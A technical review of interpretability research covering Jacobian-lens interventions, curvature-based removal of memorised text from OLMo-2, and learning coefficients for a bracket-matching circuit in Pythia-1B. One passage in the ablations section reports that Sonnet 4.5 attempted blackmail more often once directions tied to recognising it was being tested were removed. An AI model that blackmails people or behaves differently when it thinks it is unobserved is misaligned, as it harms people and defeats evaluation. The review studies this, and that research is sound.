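*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for a different behaviour, measured as an acceptance rate. Swapping the J-space component had no effect on any test item. The acceptance rate stayed between 0.450 and 0.467 whether the component used 5 J-lens vectors or 200, and swapping random directions had no effect either. Swapping the remainder reduced the rate to zero, as did swapping the whole activation. When the activation was split using sparse autoencoder features instead, swapping either part had a large effect. A concept's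 causal role can therefore lie entirely outside the J-space.

### Ablations

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space more generally by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer. Removing directions over the widest range of layers brought Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Its performance on translation, summarisation and several other tasks fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and grammaticality judgements was nearly unaffected.

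A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. Asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model answered Gabriel García Márquez. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", it answered Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the same swap. "Spanish" was equally visible in the lens during both tasks, so an intervention is needed to show which of the concepts in a readout the model is using for a given task.

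The results of interventions can be ambiguous too. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the team removed directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 of 180. The team concludes that awareness of the test had helped prevent the blackmail. The reviewer offers a more mundane explanation for at least part of the effect. The ablation may mainly stop the model from writing these words, and what it writes in its reasoning influences what it does next.

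### What cancels in the average

Suppose that an activation represents "hot", and M is the logit of "hot" minus the logit of "cold". In a context where the model has to repeat the word, the derivative of M with respect to the activation is +1. In a context where it has to give the opposite, the derivative is −1. The average is

½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0

The model uses the activation in both contexts, but the averaged derivative is zero. If the derivative is −1 in only 10% of contexts and +1 in the rest, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The direction then looks reliable, although steering along it has the wrong effect in one context out of ten.

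Averaging absolute values, as AtP* does, would show that the activation matters, but not which word it promotes. Another option is to average separately over each kind of context, as Hernandez and colleagues did for each relation, but this gives a separate lens for each kind rather than one for all text.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe this selection in general terms. Their version averages over later positions only, without the current one. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the averaged response is

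‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the response in individual cases. The coherence factors ρ_τ and ρ_c lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ measures how much of the response remains after averaging over later token positions, and ρ_c measures how much of that remains after also averaging over contexts.

Suppose one direction produces a response of +3 in 60% of contexts and −3 in the other 40%, with no variation between positions. Then a is 3 and ρ_c is 0.2, so the averaged response is 0.6. A direction that produces a response of 0.7 in every context scores higher, although its typical effect is less than a quarter as large. The lens therefore favours directions whose effect is similar from one token to the next, such as the topic of a document, over directions whose effect changes quickly, such as word type.

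The formula does not include how much an activation varies along v. The J-space could therefore have large effects even though it accounts for a small share of the variance. That small share does not by itself show that the J-space is a privileged part of the model.

Ostrow and colleagues also object that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. In four open models, they compared the strengths of the 100 strongest directions in single-context Jacobians with those in the average, and found that the average could be quite unlike the individual matrices. They confirmed the predicted preferences with both an optimal predictor and a small transformer, on an artificial task where they could control each signal's consistency. These tests explain what the lens selects, but do not show that the same factors account for every result on Claude.

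### Results on open models

The reviewer and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts of 128 tokens. The compute grows with the number of prompts times the width of the residual stream. At a width of 5,120, 25 prompts require about 128,000 backward passes, compared with 5.1 million for 1,000 prompts. In the original paper's tests, ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000.

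The replication supported the core claims but did not reproduce every experiment. Swaps had a weak positive effect on which item the model named, and the multilingual tests worked. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which leaves open the explanation that the depth comparison on Claude was meant to rule out. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which are linearly related inside the model. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities.

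*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the interventions on three other models:

| Swap experiment | Claude | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named item | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Two-step prompts | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One concept, several questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

The third model scored highest on naming an item and lowest on the other two experiments. Being able to control a model's output with certain directions is therefore weak evidence that those directions contribute to its reasoning.

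The choice of layer can also determine whether a swap works. In *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B-it was asked for the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At earlier layers, the J-lens detected neither word, and after layer 20, later tokens had already picked up the information. For "comfortable" and "unfold", the lens first detected "comfortable" after later tokens had done so, so no layer worked. A swap may thus fail because the lens detects the concept too late, even if the model uses the concept.

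Errors in the J-lens vectors probably matter more for interventions than for reading. As the reviewer points out, removing an imperfect vector leaves part of the concept behind, and a stronger intervention amplifies the error. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write.

Results on Minerva-7B fit this assessment. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for tokens that the model represented internally but suppressed in its output. The J-lens found slightly more of them than the logit lens at every depth. For example, it found 23 against 20 between 35% and 61% of the way through the model. The paper describes the J-lens as more useful for reading the model's representations than for intervening on them. Its causal tests covered only 25 prompts, and erasing the false direction made the response worse for three of them.

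Other researchers can now run such tests without fitting their own lenses. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, offers J-lens readouts for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, pairs J-lenses with versions for the same model that use RelP's modified backward pass. Researchers can use these pairs to test whether RelP's more accurate patching estimates also lead to better averaged directions.

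## Loss curvature and the weights that carry memorised text

The derivatives so far describe changes to a model's activations. To find the weights behind a behaviour, researchers use the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, because a trained model's average gradient is close to zero. Engineers first used this curvature to find weights that a network didn't need. More recently, researchers have used it to look for the weights that let a language model recite text from its training data.

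### Optimal Brain Damage

The simplest way to shrink a network is to delete its smallest weights, but a small weight can be important if the loss is very sensitive to it. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed ranking weights by their saliency, the estimated rise in the error when one weight is set to zero:

saliency of weight k = ½ h_kk u_k²

Here u_k is the value of the weight and h_kk is the second derivative of the error with respect to it. A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 50 has a saliency of 0.25. A weight of 1 with a second derivative of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1, so the larger weight should be removed first.

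The formula assumes that training has converged, so that the gradient is zero, and that the error is close to quadratic. It also assumes that deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone, so it ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Le Cun and colleagues needed this last assumption because their network, which read handwritten postcodes, had 2,578 parameters, giving a full Hessian with about 6.5 million entries.

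Their predictions matched the real error until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that, higher-order terms and interactions between weights became too large to ignore. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no loss of performance.

*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) reports that pruning with only the diagonal of the Hessian often removes the wrong weights. Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a second derivative of 2, and the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is −1.9. Deleting either weight alone raises the error by 1, so the diagonal formula gives a rise of 2 for deleting both. The full quadratic formula gives ½ × (2 + 2 − 3.8) = 0.1. The loss is steep along each weight but nearly flat along the direction in which both shrink together, so it makes sense to measure curvature along combinations of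 weights.

### Fisher information

The Hessian is awkward to use for this in a language model, because training usually stops before convergence and the curvature can be negative in some directions. Many researchers use the Fisher information matrix instead, which describes how fast the model's predictions change:

F = average over inputs x of Σ_y p(y|x) · s sᵀ, with s = ∇ log p(y|x)

The sum is over the possible next tokens y, p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. If the weights change by a small ε, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ εᵀFε.

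For example, a model with one weight θ might give an answer with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the sigmoid. Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0. Moving θ from 0 to 0.2 should produce a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005, which matches the exact value to three decimal places.

KL divergence has a zero gradient at the current weights. This made it useless as a metric for edge attribution patching, but here it removes the need to assume that training has converged. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the closely related Gauss-Newton matrix for the same reason. The Fisher matrix also needs no labels, but it does not show whether a change in predictions is an improvement.

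### K-FAC

A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has 256 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, makes the calculation manageable by approximating the Fisher matrix as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices.

For one token, let a be the vector of activations that enters the weight matrix, and g the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the vector that comes out. The gradient for weight W_ij is then g_i a_j. The Fisher entry for the pair W_ij and W_kl is the average of g_i g_k a_j a_l, and K-FAC replaces it with the average of g_i g_k times the average of a_j a_l:

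F ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = mean of ggᵀ and A = mean of aaᵀ

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. The approximation is exact if the gradients and activations are independent. It ignores interactions between different weight matrices.

The eigenvectors of G and A give the directions of interest. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then the matrix uvᵀ is a direction in weight space with curvature λμ. For a 2×2 weight matrix, let A have eigenvalues 4 and 0.5 and let G have eigenvalues 2 and 0.1. The four directions have these curvatures:

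| | A: 4 | A: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| G: 2 | 8 | 1 |
| G: 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Moving the weights by 0.1 along the steepest direction raises the loss by ½ × 8 × 0.01 = 0.04, while the same step along the flattest raises it by 0.00025. A direction can be flat because the inputs have only small components along v, or because changing the output along u hardly affects the predictions. K-FAC estimates the curvature of each direction separately, whereas the local learning coefficient summarises the flatness around the trained weights in one number.

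### Removing flat directions from a language model

In October 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire published an experiment that removed low-curvature directions to suppress memorised text. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes the procedure:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on a random sample of training text and collect the activations and gradients.
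2. Compute G and A for a weight matrix, and from them the curvature of each direction.
3. Write the weight matrix as a weighted sum of these directions.
4. Keep the steepest directions and set the coefficients of the others to zero.

The team kept enough directions to cover a chosen share of the total curvature. In the 2×2 example, the total is 9.45 and the steepest direction accounts for 85% of it, so a 60% threshold would keep that direction and remove the other three.

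Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, this rule ignores how much of the weight matrix lies along each direction. Suppose the matrix has a coefficient of 5 along a direction with curvature 0.05 and a coefficient of 1 along a direction with curvature 0.4. Deleting the first component raises the loss by an estimated ½ × 0.05 × 5² = 0.625, and deleting the second raises it by ½ × 0.4 × 1² = 0.2, but Goodfire's rule removes the first one sooner because its curvature is lower. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the edit, also aims to compare the rule with a modified importance formula.

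The main experiments used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model. In the larger model, the team edited two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, with a threshold of 60%. They collected 1,000 passages from the training data that this model could continue word for word, and used half to choose the settings and half for testing. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations that they had not used to choose any settings. The model had to supply the last eight tokens of each quotation.

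They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet (BSN), an unlearning method that trains a mask over individual weights to raise the loss on a list of passages while preserving other text. A third edit used singular value decomposition (SVD), which drops the weakest directions of a weight matrix without measuring the curvature of the loss. The table gives the share of passages and quotations that each model still recited exactly, along with its perplexity on ordinary text, where lower values mean better predictions:

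| Model | Edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | BSN | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed quotations far better than BSN, which was trained to forget particular passages. BSN also tended to replace memorised text with nonsense. Given "The opposite of up is", the BSN-edited 7B model wrote "down" and then repeated "measure", while the K-FAC-edited model continued normally.

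On the 7B model, SVD did about as well as K-FAC without using any information about the loss, so most of the effect there doesn't depend on choosing directions by curvature. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the 1B model's quotations. Both edits also harmed the model. K-FAC, for example, raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%.

Exact recitation is a strict measure: a single wrong token counts as failure, so even a small loss of accuracy per token can lower the score sharply. If an edit left every token with a 95% chance of being right, the model would recite a 50-token passage correctly only 8% of the time. But it would recite an eight-token quotation correctly 66% of the time, far more than the 16.1% observed. Even with near-verbatim answers counted as successes, the figure for quotations was only 23.8%. General damage to the model therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

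The team also trained a vision transformer to classify images, using data in which 10% of the labels were random, so that it had to memorise those labels. After the edit, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD removed as much memorisation but recovered fewer correct labels and barely improved accuracy on new images.

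### Effects on arithmetic, facts and reasoning

Removing the flat directions affected some of the 7B model's other abilities much more than others:

| Task | Original | K-FAC | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
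| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

The team places these abilities on a spectrum from recitation to logical reasoning. On the logical benchmarks they highlight, the edited model's accuracy was 95% to 106% of the original, compared with 66% to 74% on mathematics. However, accuracy on a set of navigation puzzles, which also test reasoning, fell from 70.8% to 62.4%.

The edited model's mistakes in mathematics were often in calculation. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. The team cannot tell whether the original model memorised such sums or computes them with precise structures that few other tasks use. Either would make arithmetic depend on directions that are flat on average.

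Facts showed a similar pattern. Accuracy hardly changed for common relations such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for company CEOs, a relation that Hernandez and colleagues could barely reproduce with a linear map in GPT-J. The order of relations in this analysis reflects how readily models represent them linearly and only roughly how common they are, so frequency may not explain the difference.

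Before the edit, the team also measured how strongly each kind of text activates the steep and flat directions. In the flattest half of the directions, memorised text produced about 1.6 times as much activity as questions answered from a supplied fact. These measurements broadly predicted which tasks the edit would damage.

### Flat on average, decisive for a few sequences

Memorised text depends on flat directions, even though earlier research had found that the loss on an individual memorised example is unusually sharp. Goodfire reconciles the two findings by distinguishing the curvature for one example from the average curvature over many.

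Suppose the sample contains 10,000 sequences. One direction in weight space has a curvature of 2 on every sequence, so its average is also 2. A second direction has a curvature of 500 on one sequence and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.05. Moving the weights by 0.2 along the first direction raises the loss on every sequence by 0.04. The same step along the second raises the average loss by 0.001, but raises the loss on the one sequence by 10, making that sequence about 22,000 times less likely.

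Averaged Jacobians can miss an effect because positive and negative values cancel. The Fisher contributions of individual examples are never negative, so they don't cancel, but averaging dilutes those that only a few examples share. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, estimate that averaging shrinks the contribution of a direction used by a single example by a factor roughly equal to the number of examples in the dataset.

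Low average curvature is therefore a sign that the model rarely uses a direction, whether for a memorised passage or an uncommon skill. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sequences relied on the same memory direction, each with a curvature of 500, the direction's average curvature would be 50 and Goodfire's edit would probably keep it.

The Fisher matrix may understate the importance of memorised text for another reason. In the one-weight model, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to 0.001 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.999. A passage that the model reproduces with near certainty can therefore contribute little curvature even on its own, although a large enough change to the weights would stop the model from reproducing it. Saturated attention causes the same problem for attribution patching.

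Sharpness is not always a reliable sign of memorisation in single examples either. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. The model's transition to memorising came when its curvature on new data separated from its curvature on training data. But the curvature for an individual training example did not reflect how many copies of it the model produced.

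### Exact Fisher matrices in smaller networks

Bernstein and colleagues tested Goodfire's idea in networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training data of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. When they kept only the 45 steepest directions in its first layer, accuracy stayed near its maximum on ordinary images but was below 30% on the memorised noise. In the last layer, they could not separate ordinary images from memorised noise this way, however many directions they kept.

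When they gave 10% of the ordinary images wrong labels instead, the result depended on the data used for the Fisher matrix. Using only correctly labelled images gave a clear separation in a late layer. Including the mislabelled images weakened that separation, and it broke down across the network as a whole. Excluding memorised examples before measuring the curvature requires already knowing which ones they are.

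The team also measured how many examples contribute to each direction. In the network trained on noise images, ordinary images dominated the steep directions and the noise dominated the flat ones, as the averaging explanation predicts. In the network with wrong labels, correctly and incorrectly labelled images contributed in the same proportion throughout. Removing flat directions still partly separated the two groups in some layers, so the averaging explanation doesn't cover this case.

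Memorised examples do not necessarily have separate directions, either. Removing the nine steepest directions of a single noise image's Fisher matrix lowered accuracy over the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same with an ordinary image's Fisher matrix hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images.

A three-block transformer trained on regression problems had to infer the rule from examples in the prompt. With further training, it memorised those problems and became worse at new ones. Removing flat directions from an MLP layer recovered about half of the lost ability on new problems, while the same edit to an attention layer only made the model worse.

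A linear model shows why such an edit can help, and when it should fail. Bernstein and colleagues fit it to r informative features and d random "barcode" features that identify individual examples. With n training examples, deleting the barcode weights after fitting reduces the expected error by

label-noise variance × d / (n − r − d − 1)

With n = 200, r = 10 and d = 39, the reduction is 26% of the noise variance. This assumes the edit can separate the two kinds of features. A useful feature with too little variance becomes mixed with the barcodes, and removing flat directions removes it too. When few labels are wrong, keeping every direction works best.

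### Flat directions as a place for new edits

If flat directions hardly affect the average prediction, it might be safe to store new information in them. Ikram and colleagues edit facts in language models by changing the weights only along these low-curvature directions. In a small image-classification test, K-FAC gave results close to those from exact curvature. They report that editing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a smaller Qwen model reduced general abilities by less than 1% on average.

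This seems to conflict with Goodfire's finding that arithmetic and rare facts depend on such directions, but the size of the change matters as well as its direction. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, a similar method for teaching models new skills, give an approximate bound for each edited matrix:

change in predictions ≤ ½ κ ‖ΔW‖²

Here κ is the largest curvature among the permitted directions and ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the edit. In the flattest direction of the 2×2 example, a change of 1 raises the loss by 0.025, while deleting a coefficient of 5 raises it by 25 times as much. A small addition along a direction can therefore do little harm even when deleting the weights' whole component in that direction would do serious harm.

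The bound covers only the text used to measure the curvature. Xiao and colleagues measured it on 256 examples of web text. A rare fact that none of these examples involve would add almost nothing to κ, so the bound would not protect it.

Curvature can also help a model forget particular data. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) take a few update steps that raise the loss on a chosen set of texts, and use K-FAC to limit the effect on everything else. They report that their method changes other outputs less than earlier unlearning methods. Unlike Goodfire's edit, their method needs a list of the texts to forget.

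### How the model recites

Goodfire's ablation shows that the removed directions, taken together, were necessary for the edited models to recite most of the tested text, but not that they store it. A direction in layer 24 might hold part of a particular passage, or it might help the model choose precisely between similar tokens, which verbatim recitation requires at every step. Removing it would stop the recitation in either case. Because the team removed many directions at once, the result also doesn't show which ones the model needs to recite a given passage.

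Some of the memorised text remained accessible after the edit. When the team applied positional perturbations to the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. For BSN, it rose from 4.6 to 9.8. The edited 7B model could still recite the opening of the United States Constitution. The team does not claim to have removed the memorised text completely, and expects that further training could bring some of it back.

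Recitation also depends on parts of the model that the edit does not change. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, reports that over half of the interventions that produce memorised tokens rely only on general language-modelling components, and gives this as a reason why attempts at unlearning often degrade the whole model. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) links memorised examples to separate directions of the Hessian, but describes the causes of verbatim recitation in language models as an open question.

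Curvature may also be a poor guide to which directions work together. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, tested this by grouping small weight components of networks into mechanisms, using either Fisher geometry or which components were active at the same time. In a small network with published mechanisms, joint activity recovered them and Fisher geometry did not, contrary to the prediction that Fisher geometry would do better.

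## Learning coefficients and a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

The local learning coefficient is another way to describe the loss around the trained weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Researchers use the coefficient and related measures to follow how the parts of a language model develop during training. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared such measures with a circuit they had established by interventions in Pythia-1B.

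### Volume near the trained weights

Let K(u, v) be the rise in the loss when two weights move by u and v from their trained values. The changes that keep K below a small tolerance ε cover some area, which shrinks as ε does. The local learning coefficient λ is the exponent that describes how fast it shrinks, apart from a possible logarithmic factor:

volume of {K < ε} ≈ constant × ε^λ, as ε → 0

If K = u² + v², the region where K < ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1. If K = (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the data constrain only the sum of the two weights. The condition K < ε then means that u + v lies between −√ε and √ε. Within a fixed neighbourhood, this is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length hardly changes. Its area is therefore roughly proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights.

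Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the learning coefficient, and an unused direction adds nothing. A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ adds ¼, but the second derivative of the loss along it is zero at the trained value, so the Hessian alone can't distinguish it from an unused direction.

The coefficient does not depend on how steep the loss is. If K = 100(u + v)², the strip is ten times narrower for every ε, but its width is still proportional to √ε, so λ is still ½.

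*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposes the coefficient as a measure of a neural network's complexity and applies an estimator of it to networks of up to 100 million parameters. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapts it to a single component by varying only that component's weights. In two-layer transformers without MLPs, the attention heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training, then diverged, with different shapes for different types of head.

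The coefficients of separate components need not add up to their joint coefficient. In the strip example, holding v fixed leaves K = u², which has a coefficient of ½, and holding u fixed also gives ½. The sum is 1, but the coefficient for both weights together is ½ because they constrain the same direction.

### The sampling estimator

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw random changes to the weights, with probability

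π(u) ∝ exp(−τK(u)) · exp(−‖u‖² / 2r²)

The first factor gives more weight to changes that keep the loss low, and a larger τ strengthens this effect. The second keeps the draws within a distance set by r. The estimate q is τ times the average of K over the draws.

For a single direction with K = ½μu², the draws follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(τμ + 1/r²). The average of K is ½μ times this variance. With several directions, whose curvatures μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the contributions add up:

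q = ½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

A direction contributes almost ½ if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²), and almost nothing if it is well below. For eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, the estimate depends heavily on the settings:

| τr² | From μ = 100 | From μ = 1 | From μ = 0.01 | Estimate q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
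| 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.50 |

When τr² is small, q is roughly ½τr² times the sum of the eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature, and the steepest direction dominates. As τr² grows, q comes to depend only on the number of constrained directions, regardless of their steepness, and approaches the true coefficient of 1.5.

Researchers usually generate the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small gradient step and adds random noise. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that SGLD-based estimators need many passes through the data to converge, and proposes a different estimate of local volume that needs only a few samples. The new estimate uses KL divergence to measure changes in the model's predictions, rather than measuring changes in the loss, so it also works for networks far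 from a minimum.

### Susceptibilities

The learning coefficient indicates how tightly the data constrain a component, but not which data do so. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, shift the data slightly, for example by mixing some computer code into general text, and ask how a component responds. If h is the share of new data, the susceptibility χ is the rate at which the component's average loss over the draws changes with h, divided by the τ of the sampling formula. It equals a covariance:

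χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here φ is the increase in the overall loss when only the component's weights change, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The covariance uses samples drawn with the original data, so one set of samples per component is enough to test every shift.

The shift can be as small as a single token in its context. Suppose only one head's weights move, and three equally likely draws of those weights raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on this token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6 more than that. The covariance between the overall increase and the token's extra increase is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. Changes to the head that harm the model overall harm this prediction even more, which suggests that the head helps to make it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive value, which they call suppression, suggests that the head hinders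 the prediction. They interpret the signs only after subtracting each head's average χ over all tokens.

They computed these values for the 16 heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer to find the patterns that account for most of the variation. The first pattern was nearly the same for all heads and mainly separated word beginnings from word endings. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second.

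The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it divided the heads into two groups. One group was exactly the five heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Prior Art" has occurred once, the circuit predicts "Art" after the next "Prior". In the data, the second pattern separated such repetitions from word endings. The heads divided the same way in three further models trained from different random starting points.

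Since the circuit was already known, the result shows that susceptibilities can recover a real grouping of heads. A researcher without the earlier ablations would still have to work out what the groups do. The third pattern, involving closing brackets, matched known heads less clearly. Susceptibilities for single tokens also had very little correlation with the change in loss after ablating a head, so they provide different information and cannot replace ablations.

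Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the method to Pythia-14M. They took 780,000 tokens in context and gave each a vector with one susceptibility per attention head. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their vectors should be similar. The team linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance, which is the share of a group's links that leave it.

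The search found 510 interpretable clusters, such as the exponent 2 in algebraic expressions, opening brackets after function names, and words like "thus" and "therefore". Half of the clusters matched sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one small model. But the clusters group tokens by how the model responds to them, and neither result shows which components produce a prediction.

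### A bracket circuit established by interventions

Ji and colleagues wanted a task whose correct algorithm is known, so they could check the geometry against a mechanism. They chose nested brackets of four types, such as "( [ ] { } )". If the next token is a closing bracket, it has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. A program can keep track of that bracket with a stack, a list where it adds each opening bracket to the end and removes it when it closes.

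Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from different points in training. Ji and colleagues looked for the circuit in the final one, without using any geometry. They ablated components, traced their effects on later ones and tested what information they carry, and assigned 26 components to five stages:

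| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Find the required bracket type | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Choose the matching closing bracket | The MLP of layer 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

The strongest evidence comes from a deletion test. The team identified 24 directions that encode the contents of the stack and deleted them from the outputs of the stage-two components. Accuracy on closing brackets in new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. In another test, the team restricted 24 components to the directions it had identified for tokens, positions, the stack and the answer. The model kept 76% of its original logit difference between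 the right closing bracket and a wrong one, so the account covers much, but not all, of the computation.

### One response map

To see why geometry and interventions might agree, let u be a change to one component's weights and G(u) the resulting changes in the log-odds of the next token, over all the test positions. Ji and colleagues call G the response map. They let K(u) be the average KL divergence from the original predictions to the modified ones. Near u = 0,

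G(u) ≈ Ju and K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀFu, with F = JᵀΣJ

J is the Jacobian of the response map, and Σ converts changes in log-odds into changes in the predicted probabilities. The matrix F is the component's Fisher information. If the rank of J (the number of independent directions in which the component can move the predictions) is constant near u = 0, the learning coefficient is half that rank.

The same map also describes interventions. A change to the component's weights affects the rest of the network only through the component's output, so keeping the original weights and patching in the changed output at every position gives exactly the same predictions as changing the weights. Scaling the output by 1 + g is one such intervention, and for small g its effect is about ½g² times what Ji and colleagues call the gain Fisher.

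Suppose G = s(u + v) and Σ = 1. For any nonzero s, J has rank 1, so the coefficient is ½. The trace of F, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is 2s². If training raises s from 1 to 10, the trace and the effect of any small intervention both grow by a factor of 100, but the coefficient stays the same. On this account, a component can become much more important without any change in its learning coefficient.

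These relations hold for small changes, but zero-ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, is usually a large one.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

SGLD moved too far from the trained model for this comparison. Ji and colleagues ran the sampler with standard settings and measured how far it had moved the weights by the end. The median distance was 3 to 7 times the typical size of a weight, depending on the step size, and no run ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Most of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. The sampler's gradient steps had partly retrained the model on the test batch, so the average loss fell below its starting value.

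An earlier sweep with weaker settings for the loss had the opposite problem. When the sampler moved all the weights of the final model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 expected from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens. Noise alone, without gradient steps, gave 11.59. A pull towards the trained weights strong enough to keep the sampler close to them far outweighed the loss, so the draws reflected the pull almost entirely.

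The researchers therefore drew random changes from a normal distribution and used only those that left the predictions almost unchanged, with an average KL divergence of at most 0.02, for example. K was close to quadratic in this region, so they could also compute the estimate from the Fisher eigenvalues with the formula for q. They did this for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints.

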